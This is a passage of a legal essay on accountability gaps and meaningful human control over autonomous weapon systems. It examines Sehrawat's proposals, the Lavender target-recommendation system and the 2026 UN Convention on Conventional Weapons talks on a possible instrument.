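Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects both the comparison between humans and AWS and the view that accountability gaps are inevitable. Reliable statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so nobody can show that machines do better. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. An engineer labels the training data, a program proposes a target, an analyst trusts the proposal and a commander approves the strike. If civilians die, each person involved can blame someone else. Bo expects prosecutors to rely less on direct intent and more on failures to supervise and on risks that the defendant could have foreseen. At the time of writing, Bo knew of no prosecution for a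 war crime committed with an AWS or another AI-enabled targeting system.

Foreseeability may be hard to apply to software that nobody fully understands. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opaque systems widen the gap because people can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. This opacity would make a particular attack hard to explain. It matters less for a charge based on risk, since a commander can learn from tests that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in fifty without knowing why.

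Bo also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, the pilot remained the focus of blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A junior officer who switches on an AWS could be blamed in the same way. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, proposes spreading the consequences. For example, the manufacturer might compensate the victims, while the commander loses a promotion and others face criminal charges. Krupiy, in *Regulating a Game Changer*, would extend criminal accountability to senior political leaders and defence officials. Sehrawat similarly says that states should provide for punishing the commander, designer and programmer, but he does not say how much fault each must have, or what happens if none is at fault.

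### Sehrawat's four options

Sehrawat ends with four possible solutions, two of which he hardly examines. He says existing law does not suit weapons that make decisions without a human, and he would prefer new rules. This is hard to reconcile with his approval of Dunlap, who mainly argued that existing law can cope. He lists a ban as the next option but sets it aside because the article is not about banning AWS, although he earlier called a ban a reasonable way to prevent offences.

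His third option is to permit defensive systems and ban offensive ones. His main example is Iron Dome, which works out which rockets threaten people, ignores those that will fall on empty ground, and harms no one directly when it destroys a rocket in the air. Sehrawat concludes that such systems keep a human element, so it is feasible to hold the commander liable. Yet he has just described Iron Dome as working without human interference. Iron Dome is attractive because it is unlikely to kill civilians. That reduces the need to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't establish who is responsible. Guiora, Sehrawat's source for the Nablus story, had excluded Iron Dome and other defensive systems from discussion.

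Limiting AWS to defensive use is also the wrong restriction. Sehrawat's other example is the SGR-1, a stationary robot that guards the border between the two Koreas. The political scientist Heather Roff said that it could originally detect, target and shoot intruders from two miles away, and compared it to a sophisticated landmine. After bad publicity, South Korea required a human operator to approve each shot. In its original form the robot was as defensive as Iron Dome, but it could have killed a North Korean soldier crossing the border to surrender. Iron Dome, as Sehrawat notes, can engage aircraft, and the *Vincennes* was defending itself when it destroyed an airliner. Allowing AWS to fire only at unmanned rockets and shells would protect civilians better.

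The fourth option, standard operating procedures, is by far the best. The armed forces would write rules for designing, maintaining and using AWS, and a commander who fell below that standard of care could face punishment. Sehrawat does not connect this with *Kick*, but the two fit together well, because a court trying an officer for negligence needs to know what a careful officer would have done. Suppose the procedures require a commander to check for civilian traffic before each launch and to ground any model that has misidentified a vehicle. An officer who skipped the check before launching a weapon that hit a bus would have no easy excuse. The prosecutor would not need to treat the machine as a subordinate or show that its software committed a crime.

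The same procedures would protect an officer who followed them but whose weapon hit the bus anyway. That is fair to the officer if the procedures are demanding. But Sehrawat wants the military to write them, and an army that set itself a low standard could shield its commanders from the charges the procedures are supposed to make possible. He recommends that legal advisers be available when the military drafts and applies the procedures, but he proposes no outside body to review them.

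## Sehrawat's 2025 article and the law on human control now

*Autonomous weapon systems and meaningful human control* (Sehrawat, 2025), published in the *International Journal of Law & Information Technology*, addresses how much of the decision to attack must stay with people. The standard operating procedures that Sehrawat recommended in the Florida article would not settle that question. The following account of the 2025 article's argument is based on its abstract.

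The term "meaningful human control" in the title predates the article. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with making it central to the debate, through papers arguing that the law should require such control over each individual attack. The organisation is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which concerns the legal review of new weapons and does not mention human control.

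Sehrawat defines meaningful human control as the degree of human agency and moral responsibility retained in decisions to use force. He stresses that people must act on good information, both in deliberate targeting, where staff plan an attack in advance, and in dynamic targeting, where a target turns up during an operation.

If control is defined as a degree, even very little control can meet the definition. An officer who glances at a name on a screen and presses "approve" keeps some agency and perhaps a good deal of responsibility. The definition needs a minimum to exclude such cases, and the abstract does not give one. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (Faris, 2026) draws on Article 36's work and comes closer to a usable test. It requires people to make informed, deliberate choices about lethal force, with enough time and data for a real judgment.

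### Control from design to supervision

Sehrawat concludes that meaningful human control, from a weapon's design through its use, is essential to using AWS lawfully and ethically. He wants weapon reviews and operator training to include it, and calls for limits on how forces use the weapons. A hypothetical weapon that circles over a battlefield and attacks tanks can illustrate these requirements.

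Engineers make the first decisions. They choose which features identify a tank, how long the weapon can fly and whether an operator can call it off. If they leave out a way to call it off, training operators later cannot make up for the omission. They also decide how to test the weapon. If they test it only on clean tanks in open desert, nobody will know how it responds to a combine harvester. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), treats testing in realistic and varied conditions as essential to making human control meaningful.

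The legal review comes next. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 does not bind the United States, though American forces review weapons under their own rules. Reviewers could approve the tank hunter for an evacuated front line but not for towns. But they review the weapon before anyone uses it, so they cannot judge a particular attack, and the manufacturer may replace its software a month later.

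The commander who plans the mission can then confine the weapon to a certain area and hour, after checking what else is likely to be there. At launch, an operator has to decide whether the plan still fits the facts. Training matters most at this stage, because an operator who knows that the weapon confuses harvesters with tanks will look for farms on the map. After launch, a supervisor can stop the weapon only with a working radio link, a picture of what it is about to hit and enough time to react.

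People do not need to exercise the same control at every stage. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) starts from the duties that attackers already have, such as choosing the means likely to harm civilians least and cancelling an attack when circumstances change. Relying on an AWS may sometimes satisfy those duties, but at other times a person may have to be closely involved. Control during planning and launch may be enough if the tank hunter flies for twenty minutes over an evacuated front line, but it would not be enough over a road that refugees use.

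Spreading control over several stages, however, creates a risk that people at one stage will rely on those at another to prevent mistakes. The engineers may assume that commanders will keep the weapon away from farms, while the commander assumes that a weapon that passed its review can recognise a harvester. Sehrawat's demand that control run from design through use is useful only if the people at each stage tell those at the next what limits apply. Reviewers could list the conditions in which the weapon is lawful, and commanders could be ordered to stay within them.

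### Approval without time or information

Lavender, a system that Israeli forces have used in Gaza, illustrates how little a human decision may achieve. According to Faris, it reportedly analysed data on 2.3 million residents and generated up to 37,000 potential targets. It only nominates people as targets, and a human must authorise any strike, so it is not an AWS and there is formally a human in the loop.

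If an officer spent half an hour checking each of 37,000 names, the work would take 18,500 hours, or almost nine years of forty-hour weeks. Fifty officers could finish it in a little over nine weeks if they did nothing else. An army could assign that many, but it would lose much of the speed it wanted from the system. Five officers working to the same deadline would have three minutes for each name.

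Information matters as much as time. An officer who sees a name and a recommendation, but not the data behind them, can agree or refuse but cannot check the recommendation. The approval then shows only that someone accepted the machine's recommendation, not that anyone judged whether the person was a fighter or who else was in the building. Because the officer signed the approval, it is easier to blame the officer than the people who decided how many names the officer had to clear in a day.

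This argument concerns what the numbers make possible and does not prove that Israeli officers were careless. Faris relies on public sources, including investigative journalism, and does not attribute particular attacks to particular systems. But the study's main conclusion seems right. Human control is limited by how many possible attacks a system generates in a given time, compared with how long people need to examine them. Faris would therefore regulate the pace and review of decisions rather than treat autonomy as either on or off. An AI gunsight that can only hold back a shot the soldier has chosen to take adds to human control, while Lavender can weaken it without being autonomous.

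Public statements about the battlefield often blur this difference. During the November 2026 talks in Geneva, the director of the Stop Killer Robots campaign said that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" was in use on the battlefield. Lavender is an example of AI in the targeting cycle, but it is not a weapon that attacks without further human action.

### Lawful weapons that need control

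Sehrawat's 2025 conclusion is compatible with his assumption in the Florida article that AWS can be lawful, because setting conditions for a weapon's lawful use presupposes that it can be used lawfully. In the Florida article, though, he mostly asked whom to punish after an attack had gone wrong. If control has to be part of the design, reviewers could reject a weapon before it harms anyone, on the grounds that its operators cannot predict or restrain it.

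It is unknown whether Sehrawat held this view in 2017. He later cited the 2017 article, but never for a claim about how much control the law requires. In the 2025 article, he may therefore have changed his mind, developed his earlier argument or restated it.

His conclusion could also mean two things. Sehrawat may think that existing law already requires meaningful human control, because without it attackers cannot meet their duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Or he may think that states ought to adopt it as a new rule. Faris notes that the phrase comes from policy and not from any treaty, so the first reading depends on how one interprets existing law. States also disagree about whether existing law requires such control.

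### The UN talks up to November 2026

As of December 2026, no treaty expressly requires meaningful human control over AWS. The ordinary rules on attacks apply, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons. Efforts to add to these rules have centred on the Convention on Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

The UN General Assembly can press those states to act but cannot make the rules for them. Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (1 December 2025), was its last on the subject before the Convention's review conference in November 2026. The Assembly called on the parties to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also stressed the role of humans in the use of force but did not define how large that role should be.

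A group of government experts adopted the elements on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. They agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description would exclude Lavender as long as a person has to authorise each strike. It might also exclude a missile defence system that can destroy only unmanned rockets, because such a system kills nobody when it works as intended, even though it is an AWS on the usual definition.

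The experts' wording may be broader than it looks. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon, whereas the final text covers components "operating together". That could include a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, even if the battery could fire without it. In a network where different sensors find, confirm and track a target, nobody may know in advance which sensors will contribute to an attack. Sari suggests that equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need an Article 36 review, and says it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

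Accounts differ on how much the elements say about human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial, automatically generated transcript, records a preparatory meeting where delegates discussed the result the week after the experts finished. The experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the text required control and human judgment and specified how people exercise them. The United States praised the same paragraphs. Panama regretted that the report lacked some practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions. These accounts can all be true if the experts kept the principle but cut some of the instructions for carrying it out, which matter more than the principle to an officer with three minutes for each name.

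The review conference ended early on 21 November. Its president, Julien Thoeni, said states had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes him explaining that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The conference did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, the experts will recommend whether it should be.

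### Who should decide what control means

Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

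At the September meeting, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law but said that each state should choose its own forms and methods. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and thought the weapons could reduce harm. Under this approach, a state could count three minutes and a signature as control, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting.

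In September, the United States was less firmly opposed to new work. It wanted the experts to have several more years, more meetings, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also asked for voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. Both the United States and France raised the unsettled question of when a modified system needs a new review. This is a real gap, because an update can change which objects a weapon attacks without changing anything a reviewer could see from the outside. But the United States proposed to clarify how existing rules apply, which need not create any new duty.

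India supported the agreed elements and wanted the experts to keep deliberating. It warned against stigmatising new technology and against a second set of rules made elsewhere, and asked states to consider one another's different security situations. India did not call for a binding treaty in its statement.

The ICRC wants one, with two limits that the experts did not include in the draft it commented on in August. The first would ban AWS that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. These rarely change to civilian use, but other objects can do so before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries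 soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use, looking the same throughout.

These limits would do more for civilians than a general requirement of human control, because nobody would have to agree on what "meaningful" means before applying them. They would ban the South Korean border robot in its original form but allow a defence against incoming rockets. They would not cover Lavender, because it is not an autonomous weapon but software that recommends targets to a human with the authority to kill them. Sehrawat's emphasis on informed decisions is more useful there, provided that someone turns it into a rule setting a minimum amount of time and evidence.

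Any one of the 128 parties can block a decision, so some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the UN framework. Supporters of binding rules could then write a treaty without Russian or American consent. But it would bind only the states that joined it, and some of the biggest arms producers opposed binding rules in Geneva.
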